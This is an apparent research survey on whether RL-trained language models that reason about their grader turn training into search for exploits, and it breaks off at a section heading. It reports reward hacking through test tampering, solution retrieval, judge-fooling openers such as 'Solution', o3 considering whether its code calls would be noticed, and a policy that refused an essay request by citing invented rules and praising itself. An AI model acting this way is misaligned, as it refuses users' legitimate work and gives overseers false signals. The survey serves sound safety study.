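# Whether policies that reason about their grader turn reinforcement learning into internal search

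## Graders, policies and the argument in outline

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine-learning system by scoring what it does. The system attempts a task, a scoring process gives the attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at mathematics, programming, conversation and many other tasks.

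Researchers disagree about what this second stage produces. Some think it gives the model something like habits, because the algorithm strengthens whatever the model happened to do when it scored well. Others think a capable enough model learns what the scoring process rewards and aims its work at that. Both groups can agree about how the algorithm works and still disagree about whether a model that understands its own scoring will use its reasoning to search for high scores, which the algorithm itself does not do.

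### A coding model and its grader

Suppose a company is training a language model to fix bugs. Each task consists of a code repository and a written description of a bug. The model reads files, runs commands, edits the code and submits a patch. Automated tests then run on the patched code, and a second language model, the judge, reads the patch and rates its quality from 0 to 10. A formula combines the test results and the rating into a single number.

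The model in training is the *policy*. Formally, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, in this case each patch the model might write. The tests and the judge form the *grader*, and the number they produce is the *reward*. In other settings the grader is a person or a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings.

Tests and language-model judges have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), an account of how the Chinese developer trains its coding models, points out that tests take little compute and are fairly hard to fool but cover only a small part of what a programmer wants. Judges capture more of the intent, but a policy that is getting stronger can learn to exploit them.

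An *exploit* is an output that scores highly without doing what the designers wanted. The Qwen researchers rewarded policies for passing tests, and some policies searched the repository's history for traces of the real fix, tampered with the tests, or fetched the published solution from the internet. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and added a monitor of the model's actions, the share of benchmark tasks solved through exploits fell from 29% to under 1%, and the share solved without them rose from 40% to 61%.

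An *adversarial input* is an exploit that works by triggering an error in the grader's judgment. A patch copied from the internet is not an adversarial input, because the code fixes the bug and the tests are right to pass it. Adversarial inputs can be crude. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025) gave language-model judges responses that contained no answer, only an opening such as "Thought process:" or "Solution". Some judges marked these as correct up to 80% of the time. The equivalent for the bug-fixing model would be a code comment that makes the judge rate a bad patch at 10.

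*Reward hacking* means obtaining reward through exploits, and a policy can do it without any understanding. For example, a model can drift into opening every response with a phrase that its judge scores highly, while having no concept of a judge. A model with *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of what it is and of whether it is being trained, tested or used, can also reason about how it is judged. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives an example from a training snapshot of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model was given a coding task that was impossible as stated. Its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, included speculation about whether "hidden tests" would run after it submitted and catch its workaround. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this *metagaming*,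 meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as described.

### Two ways to use a score

A *policy gradient*, the standard way to train language models on rewards, uses the score to adjust the policy. For each bug, the policy writes several patches, say eight, choosing words at random according to its own probabilities. The grader scores each patch, and the algorithm compares each score with the group average. It then changes the model's weights slightly, so that patches above the average become more probable and patches below it less probable. This cycle repeats thousands of times with new bugs. *Local shaping* is this process of making many small updates to behaviour that the policy already produces.

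The grader never scores a patch that the policy did not write, so the score it would have given does not affect the update. The patch's probability may still change, because the same weights produce every patch and an update that favours one will favour others like it.

The Qwen team's records suggest which behaviour such updates would favour. The policy retrieved a ready-made solution in about 4% of attempts, and those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. It tampered with the testing machinery about twice as often, and those attempts passed only 41% of the time. Leaving aside differences between tasks, a policy gradient acting on these attempts would make the policy retrieve solutions more and tamper with the tests less, although the designers object to both.

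An *argmax search* would put the same grader to another use. It would run the grader on every possible patch and keep the one with the highest score. No computer can do this for real code, where the possible patches are astronomically many. The practical approximation is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n outputs and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. How likely the policy was to write a given patch makes no difference to a true argmax search. If some odd comment pushes the judge's rating to 10, and honest patches never get above 9, the search returns a patch with the odd comment every time. (With a plain pass/fail grader the honest solutions and the exploits tie at the top, and the search has no reason to prefer either.)

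In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how much these two processes can differ. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as the only source of reward, and they listed 14 kinds of non-answer that might fool such judges, such as a lone "{". Before training, the model produced these only 19 times in 174,760 responses. In three training runs against the most vulnerable of the main judges, with no extra encouragement, the model did not exploit any flaw within 300 steps, although that judge accepted one stock non-answer on 90% of problems, a flaw that an argmax search would have found immediately.

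The researchers then fine-tuned the model to produce the non-answers occasionally and repeated the experiment. This time the policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first non-answer to take hold was the one with the highest product of how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The non-answer that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only 6. So for a policy of this size, its existing tendencies matter as much as the grader's errors.

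### What Turner claimed

The best-known statement of the local-shaping view is *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner argues that reward changes the policy by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. In the essay's words, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Turner was writing against the assumption, common in textbooks and in work on AI risk, that reinforcement learning by definition produces agents that pursue reward.

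In Turner's example, a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At the moment of reward, the robot's network is processing trash and cans, so the update strengthens routines for spotting trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it still has no motive to seize the button, because no past update has strengthened decisions made for the sake of the button.

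Turner gave three answers to the objection that training selects for policies that score well, and that a policy which pursues reward will score best. First, evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced humans, who mostly pursue other things, so selection for some quantity does not in general yield agents that aim at it. Second, selecting for reward equally selects for anything that reliably accompanies it in training. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as hard for reaching red objects. Third, an intelligent agent that already cares about putting trash away would leave the reward button alone, because it would foresee that pressing the button would retrain it to care about reward instead, and that less trash would then get put away.

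Turner stated several limits to the claim. In the essay, Turner allows that reward can become an agent's target but denies that this follows from the nature of reinforcement learning. Turner predicts that generally intelligent agents will care about reward to some lesser degree, but that it will not become the main thing they want. In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting". A model-free algorithm learns from the scores of actions the agent has taken, whereas a model-based one plans by predicting the results of actions the agent has not taken, as a chess program does.

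The bug-fixing model falls within the restriction, since it learns by policy gradient. But it is also a pretrained language model, and Turner remarked that pretraining changes the computations that reinforcement learning starts from, in ways the essay had not tried to analyse. Unlike the robot, which begins with no concept of reward, a pretrained language model has already learned from text about unit tests, reward models and reward hacking.

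### The opposing argument in six premises

The argument that local shaping does not fully explain reinforcement learning has developed piecemeal, in forum discussions and in experiments that addressed other questions. It requires six premises.

1. Policy gradients reinforce only what the policy samples.
2. Trained models represent their grader: they carry information about what scores them and what it rewards.
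3. That representation directs their behaviour.
4. It does so by search, in which the policy generates candidate outputs, evaluates them against its picture of the grader and selects among them.
5. Training and growing capability strengthen the search.
6. The policy's picture of the grader is accurate enough to stand in for the real one.

Turner also accepts the first premise, but the argument draws a different conclusion from it. If the algorithm can act only on what the policy samples, then whatever determines the samples determines where training can go. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the samples depended on chance and habit, and training did not reach the loopholes until the researchers planted them. A policy that thinks about its grader before answering might deliberately write what blind sampling would produce once in ten thousand attempts, or never.

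The relevant concept for the second and third premises is *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers include examples from o3's training, which they acknowledge are hand-picked. In one, a user asks for an odd number while a block of metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user's request. In another, the model finds the grading script in its working directory and adds an irrelevant string pattern to its code because the script checks for it.

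A model can represent its grader without being influenced by it. It might know that hidden tests exist and write the same patch it would have written anyway. Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking causally, by whether a model's behaviour changes when its belief about the grader changes and the task stays the same. A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid modification can both meet this definition. This matters for the dispute with Turner, whose main prediction concerned what agents ultimately value. The grader is exposed to the same exploits whatever the motive, so the six premises could all hold and that prediction could still be correct.

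The essayist Gwern is the clearest advocate of the fourth premise. In the LessWrong discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern argues that a model-free algorithm can train a network that runs its own reward-pursuing procedure. Suppose only the left of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no input, trained by policy gradient, learns to press the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pressing left until further training slowly changes its behavior. But if the same algorithm trains a network that sees its recent rewards, over many such switches, the trained network can adapt with its weights frozen. It presses the wrong lever a few times after the reward moves and then changes over.

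The example shows that a policy can respond to reward within its own computation. It is harder to tell whether it does so by search. Gwern notes that once the network has solved the problem, a one-line rule that counts recent rewards could replace it with far less computation, and the rule and the deliberation look alike from outside. The same difficulty arises with the bug-fixing model. It may draft three patches, predict how the judge would rate each, and submit the one with the highest predicted rating, which would be *internal search*. It may instead have learned a rule that judges like long comments.

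Højmark and colleagues give two reasons to expect something like the fifth premise, though they discuss reward-seeking in general rather than search. First, tracking the grader increases reward in many training environments, so more reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to discover the strategy and rely on it. Second, models with greater situational awareness can discover it earlier in training.

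The sixth premise gets the least attention and may be the most fragile. Metagaming, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya define it, does not require the model's reasoning to be correct. A model can recognise a test of its alignment and then wrongly conclude that the test rewards following any instructions. A policy that searches hard using a mistaken idea of its grader will find patches that would fool the grader it imagines, but the real grader may give them a low score.

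### Three conclusions of different strength

The *weak conclusion* is that grader-aware policies find exploits that blind sampling would miss. It depends on the first three premises: sampling is the bottleneck, the policy represents the grader, and that representation changes what the policy writes. It does not require the policy to search. For example, the o3 snapshot that read its grading script and pasted in the required pattern did not need to compare alternatives.

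The *middle conclusion* is that these policies choose their outputs by internal search against a model of the grader. It requires the fourth premise in addition to the earlier ones. The search can be narrow and the model of the grader can be poor, so a policy that compares two candidate patches by their likely ratings meets the description. The further claim that the distinction between local shaping and search becomes less clear as models improve also requires the fifth premise.

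The *strong conclusion* is that the pressure on the grader equals that of argmax search. It requires all six, the last two in demanding forms. An argmax search covers every possible output, while a policy reasoning in text considers perhaps a handful. Training and capability would have to close that gap, or the policy would have to be so good at proposing candidates that the outputs it didn't consider hardly mattered. The policy must also know the grader's mistakes, meaning where the grader departs from what its designers meant it to reward. A policy that knows only what the designers meant has an accurate picture of the grader in the ordinary sense and will write good patches, but it won't put argmax-like pressure on the grader.

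### What a training grader would have to withstand

How good a grader developers need depends partly on how much of this argument holds. Under local shaping, the grader only has to be right about the outputs that policies produce. Flaws in how it grades other outputs can be harmless, as they were in the unplanted runs of Lyu and colleagues. They propose auditing the grader's errors and the policy's habits together before training starts. Such an audit relies on the policy's starting habits being a fair guide to what it will try first, which may not hold for a policy that reasons about its grader.

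If the strong conclusion holds, the policy is a capable adversary that its training grader must withstand. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2023), set out an early version of this worry. Many plans for aligning an AI system rely on helper systems that train it or check it. FAR.AI judged a helper more likely to be exploited when it supplies the training signal, or when the main system has gained situational awareness. The risk also depends on how much computation the main system can spend on finding an exploit and how much it knows about the helper. FAR.AI's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every machine-learning system then in use for non-trivial tasks. Its main example was KataGo, a superhuman Go program, which lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained specifically to beat it, using less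 than 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

Turner drew the opposite lesson from the local-shaping view in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), calling robust grading unnecessary as well as extremely hard. If the strong conclusion holds, robust grading is still extremely hard, but we can no longer call it unnecessary.

Developers already face a milder form of this problem. The Qwen Team says that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves, and it plans to keep rebuilding its verifiers alongside its models. This can work while exploits appear one at a time and someone notices them. But if a policy searches for the grader's errors, each new version of the grader would have to correctly judge patches that nobody has seen yet.

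## How policy gradients differ from picking the highest-scoring output

The first premise is that policy gradients reinforce only what the policy samples. This follows fairly directly from the rule for updating the policy's weights. That rule also shows when training will end up close to an argmax search and when it will stay far from one.

### The update rule

Policy-gradient methods for language models descend from REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that Williams set out in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). After the policy produces an output y and receives a reward r, REINFORCE changes each weight w in the network by

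Δw = α (r − b) · ∂ ln π(y) / ∂w

Here π(y) is the probability the policy gave y, α is a small step size, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. The last factor gives the direction to move the weight to make y more probable. A reward below the baseline moves the weight the opposite way. Williams proved that if all weights share one step size, the average change is α times the gradient of expected reward, which points in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

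Williams described the learner's task as a search through settings of the weights for the one with the highest expected reward. The only search among outputs comes from the randomness in what the network produces. Williams contrasted this randomness with systematic search, and an argmax search is systematic in that sense.

Suppose a simplified policy has one task with a fixed list of possible outputs, and stores a separate number, called a preference, for each output. A softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. When the policy draws an output y, the preference for y changes in proportion to (r − b)(1 − π(y)), as *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) sets out. The preference for every other output y′ changes in proportion to −(r − b)π(y′). This expression doesn't include the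 score that y′ would have received.

Averaged over many draws, the push on the preference for y is

π(y) (r(y) − J)

where J is the policy's average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed this expression in detail. An output gets a strong push only if it scores well above average and the policy already produces it fairly often.

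In two of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, who trained a small model against flawed judges, one of the factors was close to zero. In the first, the researchers blocked the non-answer that had previously taken over and predicted that text posing as a system notice would replace it. The judge accepted such text on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of what the policy wrote at the start, so the notice was barely better than average, and it never spread. In the other run, the judge accepted bare assertions of correctness more often than it accepted the non-answer that took hold first. By the time the non-answer had taken hold, the policy had stopped writing the assertions, so their higher score had no effect.

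The average reward also explains why problem difficulty mattered. No exploit took hold in any run on easy problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of responses to easy problems, compared with 19% to 23% on hard ones. An accepted non-answer on an easy problem therefore exceeded its group's average reward by much less, and its weight in the update was less than half as large.

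Policy gradients can at first favour a lower-scoring output over the best one if the policy already produces it more often. Mei and colleagues give an example with three outputs, which score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, the average score is 0.149. The push on each output is its probability times the difference between its score and the average. That is 0.01 × 0.851, or about 0.009, for the best output and 0.05 × 0.751, or about 0.038, for the second-best, so training at first favours the second-best by more than four to one. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the best output gets the larger push and training converges on it quickly.

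### A one-in-a-billion exploit

Suppose every normal answer to a task scores 0.7, a single exploit scores 1.0, and the starting policy writes the exploit once in a billion attempts. The average reward is then almost exactly 0.7, so the exploit scores about 0.3 above average, and the expected push on it is one billionth of that, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the policy wrote the exploit 10% of the time, the push would be about 90 million times larger.

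That tiny update toward the exploit is an average over runs. If each sample has a 10⁻⁹ chance of being the exploit, a training run that draws a million samples has about a 0.1% chance of containing it even once, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001. In the other 99.9% of runs, the grader's mistake has no effect on the policy. An argmax search over a list that includes the exploit, by contrast, picks it every time.

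One lucky draw would probably not be enough either. GRPO, a widely used variant of policy gradient that compares outputs within a group, also divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. If one of eight outputs is the exploit and the other seven score 0.7, the exploit is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, whether it scored 0.71 or far higher, so it gets the same credit in both cases. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, each non-answer that took hold did so only after 234 to 804 rewarded responses.

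Mei and colleagues proved that this kind of policy eventually converges on the highest-scoring output, whatever that output's starting probability. Their proof assumes exact gradients, meaning that each update uses the true score of every output instead of a sample. At the step size they analyse, the exploit in the one-in-a-billion example would still need several billion exact updates to become common. Convergence can take even longer for tasks with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs cases in which the preference for the best action falls for a long time before it recovers.

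All of this assumes the policy has no information about its grader. If it had some, the exploit's starting probability could be far higher than one in a billion.

### The penalized optimum

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π0, so that the model does not lose its earlier abilities. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the new policy, π, from π0, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π0(y)) over outputs y sampled from π.

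This objective has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Setting the derivative for each output to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives ln π(y) = ln π0(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Hence

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

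In the one-in-a-billion example, the ideal policy's odds of writing the exploit rather than a normal answer are 10⁻⁹ × exp(0.3/β). The exploit becomes more likely than a normal answer when 0.3/β exceeds ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7, which happens when β is below about 0.0145. The ideal policy writes the exploit once in 50 million answers at β = 0.1, 0.3% of the time at β = 0.02, and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.01.

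Policy gradients become much more like picking the highest-scoring output as β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting policy, shrinks towards zero. The ideal policy then puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective doesn't depend on the starting policy. Lyu and colleagues trained without this penalty, so in theory the best possible result of their runs was whatever the judge would accept most often.

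However, the formula describes the optimal policy, which sampled training may never reach. A run at β = 0.01 that never samples the exploit gets no signal to move towards it.

Training can approach the highest-scoring output in stages if the policy still sometimes samples better exploits. Lyu and colleagues ran four trials with two planted non-answers. The policy initially wrote one more often, and the judge accepted the other more often. The more frequent one took hold first in all four trials, but in three of them the one with the higher acceptance rate overtook it before the run ended at step 300. Once the first non-answer filled most of the samples, the average reward rose to nearly that non-answer's acceptance rate, so only an output that the judge accepted more often could still score above average.

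A pass/fail grader gives all accepted outputs the same reward, so the ideal policy under the penalized formula keeps the starting policy's relative odds among them. If one accepted answer in ten was an exploit before training, one in ten will be afterwards. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calls this filtering and tests how far real training departs from it.

One experiment used a tiny network trained on 64 multiplication problems, with so few possible answers that the probability of each could be computed at every step. The grader accepted the right answer to each problem and also one wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own acceptable wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% across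 ten runs. At a higher learning rate, the share of the common wrong answer rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average.

This happens because all problems share the same weights. When the grader accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on all of them, and when the grader rejects it, training makes it less likely. In a control version with separate parameters for each problem, the number of problems that shared the mistake made no difference.

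This qualifies the first premise. A policy may become more likely to try a trick on a bug where it has never tried it, because the trick was rewarded on other bugs. The grader's score still affects the policy only through samples, but those samples can come from other bugs. Sharing also favours exploits that work on almost any task, such as a lone "{", over those that depend on the details of one task.

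### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, the practical approximation to an argmax search, can only choose among outputs that the model has written. The chance that it returns a given output is at most n times the chance that the model writes that output in one attempt. If the model writes an exploit once in a billion attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a billion. A developer would have to sample about 700 million answers to each question to get the exploit half the time.

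Best-of-n and policy gradients differ in how they respond to an exploit once the model has sampled it. If a model writes some exploit 1% of the time and nothing else scores higher, best-of-100 returns it for 63% of questions without any training. A policy gradient makes the exploit slightly more likely with each update, so it needs many updates to reach that rate. The policy then retains the change and needs only one attempt per question to produce the exploit.

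Errors that are common among a model's ordinary answers can make best-of-n unreliable even when n is fairly small. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which quality fell once n exceeded 16. The preference labels had 25% noise, about the level of disagreement among human raters. According to *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), larger values of n raise both the score and the risk of reward hacking. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) explains that the outputs most at risk are those the original model was unlikely to write, and a larger n brings in more of them.

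With the right settings, sampling and selecting can also come close to the penalized optimum. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a variant that draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. For a given average reward, this variant moves only slightly further from the starting model than the penalized optimum does. The two methods can therefore apply similar average pressure to a grader, and neither makes it much easier to reach an output that the starting model almost never writes.

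### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes this difference more generally. A *direct optimizer* works out the best response to each situation as it arises. The standard example is a chess program that explores a tree of possible moves. An *amortized optimizer* learns a mapping from situations to good responses during training and then just applies it. It is called amortized because learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, which is spread over later uses that each take little.

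Millidge classifies policy gradients as amortized because they use reward only to update the policy. This supports Turner's view that a trained policy repeats and generalizes what earned reward before. Millidge expects such a policy to stay fairly close to its past behaviour in new situations, since its behaviour is limited by how far its network generalizes. A direct optimizer with enough computation can act in ways completely unlike anything it did before.

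One commenter on the essay compares training a policy with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n is direct, because the developer must search for every question by generating many samples and choosing the best with a reward model. Training a policy on the same reward model is amortized, because the search happens once, during training, and the policy then produces good outputs in a single attempt. The commenter adds that, in measurements of the two methods, true quality declines along different curves as optimization against the reward model increases, which suggests that the distinction matters in practice.

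The main objection to the distinction is that capable systems mix the two types of optimization, and Millidge largely concedes this. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, ran a tree search that used a learned policy to suggest promising moves and a learned value function to judge positions. People act on habit when a task is familiar and plan when it is new. Millidge thinks advanced AI will probably be a hybrid too, though mainly amortized. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary by another LessWrong writer, recommends treating the two types as ends of a spectrum.

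Some commenters argued that a system's training method does not determine what it does when it runs. Training by amortized optimization could produce a network that does its own direct optimization, if that is the best way to earn reward. In a postscript, Millidge considers powerful search within a single pass through a network unlikely, because the pass has a fixed length and no room for branching. But a language model's earlier output becomes input to its later passes, and Millidge describes chain-of-thought prompting as drawing out a very basic form of direct optimization.

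Another commenter asked what makes direct optimization special, since a language model set to choose its most probable next word also computes an argmax. Direct optimization maximizes the grader's score, whereas the language model maximizes probability. Unless training has already made high-scoring outputs probable, the model's choice may not be what the grader would score highest.

Millidge's distinction between direct and amortized optimization describes the training algorithm well but leaves open what the trained policy does when it runs. Policy gradient training can be entirely amortized and still produce a policy that plans its answers, so evidence about the algorithm alone cannot rule out such planning.

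### Policies that learned to fool their judges

When a training run went wrong, Zhao and colleagues first noticed that empty openers such as "Solution" can fool language-model judges. The policy's responses had suddenly shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, little more than these openers, and the judge kept rewarding them. The policy probably learned this exploit through reinforcement alone, without any insight into the judge. Ordinary solutions often begin with such phrases, so the policy only had to stop writing sooner.

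*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more elaborate result. The researchers, at Meta and Yale, took gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as their standard of quality. They trained smaller judges on its ratings, then used those judges to train policies to follow general instructions. Some judges gave a score straight away, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

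Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this. Policies trained against the reasoning judges got high scores from both those judges and gpt-oss-120b, but this no longer looked like success once the researchers read the outputs of the strongest policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

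When a user asked this policy for a 350-word essay on habits, it refused and cited a platform rule. It then wrote a line suggesting that the response had ended, an assessment praising the refusal, and an invented rule that forbade exactly this kind of essay. The researchers inspected 100 outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores after they rewrote its instructions to catch the strategy. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time, close to the 92% that OpenAI's o3 achieved.

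A policy trained by pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two responses and picks the better one, developed a related trick of inventing extra requirements, attributing them to the user, and satisfying them. GPT-4.1 tended to take the requirements as real and marked down the competing response for ignoring them.

Similar reports come from training with rubrics, in which a judge grades each answer against written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions earlier work in which policies added long evaluations of their own answers and fooled the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of real quality, bias and noise. A policy gradient responds to the total, so it reinforces an output that scores well because of the judge's bias just as it would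 a better output with the same score.

The policies Lyu and colleagues studied almost certainly didn't need a model of the judge. The product of a non-answer's frequency and acceptance predicted both which non-answer would take hold first and when, with the step at which it took hold roughly inversely proportional to that product. That leaves little for knowledge of the judge to explain.

The Llama policy is a harder case. It answered without a chain of thought, so it did not plan its deception in one. Its self-assessments read as if addressed to an evaluator, and its weights may well have carried some information about how evaluators behave. But the formula π(y)(r(y) − J) does not depend on that information. If refusals followed by praise happened to score above average, training would have made them more common whether or not anything in the network represented a judge.

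Still, an output this elaborate would have been extremely rare in the starting policy, so training should have missed it, as with the one-in-a-billion exploit. A likely explanation is that parts of the trick were rewarded separately. Suppose a trick has three parts, and each appears independently in one output in a thousand. The complete trick then appears once in a billion outputs. If only the complete trick earns extra reward, training on a million samples will almost certainly miss it. But those samples contain about a thousand examples of each part, so if each part earns a little reward on its own, training can make all three common enough to occur together.

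The set-up favoured this kind of gradual improvement. Liu and colleagues averaged the judge's possible scores from 0 to 9, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using a single whole-number score, so even a small shift towards higher scores increased the reward. The training curves rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy had discovered an effective strategy after enough exploration. The curves do not show the order in which the parts of the strategy appeared. Policies that started from two other models did not reach the same level, which the researchers attribute to differences in the starting model.

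The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. This might be because the policy understood judges in general, or because different judges make similar mistakes, so an exploit that training finds in one works on others. A sophisticated exploit is therefore weak evidence that the policy reasoned about its grader.

Blind reinforcement leaves many of a judge's errors unexploited. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found widespread errors by deliberately searching for them. But a small policy trained against one of the vulnerable judges learned to exploit it in only 5 of 10 runs on a set of mathematics problems, and the policy missed another judge's weaknesses altogether.

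### Can training find what the base model could not produce?

In a closely related debate, researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things the base model (the model before this training) could already do sometimes. They have mostly considered correct solutions rather than exploits.

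The best-known evidence for the second view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). It measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models often do better than their base models on the first attempt. With many attempts the advantage disappears, and the base model sometimes solves problems that the trained one no longer can. The researchers concluded that the base models already contained all of the trained models' reasoning paths.

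*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct sample supplies no successful reasoning to reinforce, and these are the problems on which a model would have to learn something new. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in one simple setting, training succeeds if the base model chooses the right subtask often enough at the start and otherwise settles on a poor solution. Bad reasoning that occasionally reaches the right answer also earns reward, so training can strengthen it at the expense of good reasoning.

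Other researchers do find new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training instead of comparing totals. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, a larger number became unsolvable, so the total hid the gains. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves a model's simple skills until it can chain them into solutions that the base model never produced, much as a three-part trick is assembled gradually.

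The surveys take intermediate positions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL, a project with unusually long training runs. Its model kept learning to solve new problems on some difficult tasks but stopped improving on others. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task.

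Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as impossible for the base model. A softmax policy gives every output some probability, so a model that fails 256 times still has some chance of success. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256 attempts. A training run that samples a million answers to problems of this kind will contain about 100 correct ones. Researchers could truthfully report that the base model failed and that training then taught it to succeed, even though training only reinforced successes the policy had already produced by chance.

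The same reasoning applies to exploits. The first premise is correct about each update, but updates change the policy, so an output that was out of reach at the start can become common after thousands of them. The one-in-a-billion exploit stays out of reach because only the complete exploit earns extra reward. For exploits that earn reward in stages, reinforcement alone may eventually achieve most of what a search would. A policy that reasoned about its grader would have its greatest advantage with exploits that earn reward only when complete, because it could put the parts together before being rewarded for any of them.

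## Whether trained models represent their grader

To assemble a many-part exploit before earning any reward for it, a policy needs some information about its grader. The second premise is that trained models have information about their grader and what it rewards. Researchers have looked for it by reading the chain of thought for remarks about graders and by examining the model's *activations* (the numbers its network computes as it processes text) for information that the model never writes down.

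### Four states that are easy to confuse

A model has *test awareness* if it believes that it is being tested. It can believe this without thinking about feedback, since it may have been told so in the prompt. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) told AI agents that they were being evaluated, and the agents performed about as well as before, although telling them what the evaluation measured did change the results. An agent that is told it is being evaluated and carries on with its task has test awareness but has not metagamed.

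Metagaming requires a model to reason about feedback or oversight that the task description leaves out. It can occur without *grader awareness*, which means internally representing that a grader exists and what it may reward. In an example from Schoen and Nitishinskaya, a snapshot of o3 was told not to use code for intermediate calculations. The model considered whether anyone would notice if it ran code during its private reasoning, concluded that the calls would be visible, and followed the instruction. It reasoned about a monitor but expressed no view about which answers would score well.

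Grader awareness can also occur without reward-seeking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that most of the grader awareness researchers detected in coding tasks seemed to be a passive belief that a grader would score the work. Reward-seeking begins only when such a belief changes the model's patch.

The second premise requires grader awareness, which includes some idea of what the grader rewards. Most published figures are for test awareness, which is much easier to measure. Test awareness is only indirect evidence for the premise, because a model can recognise that it is being tested without knowing what the grader rewards.

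### Metagaming in o3's training

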